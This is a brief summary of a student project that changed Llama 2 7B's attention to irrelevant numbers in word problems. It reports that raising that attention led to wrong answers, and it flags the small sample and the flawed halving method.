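*Understanding LLM Attention on Useless Numbers in Word Problems*, a small student project, changed the attention that Llama 2 7B gave to an irrelevant number. In one problem, Jack has 7 coasters, loses 2 and gets 3 badges. With moderately increased attention to the irrelevant number, the model often gave that number as its answer, such as 3 coasters. Halving the number's attention scores seemed to improve accuracy, but each setting was tested on only 30 problems. Halving is also an unreliable way to reduce attention, because it raises a negative score and so increases the token's weight.
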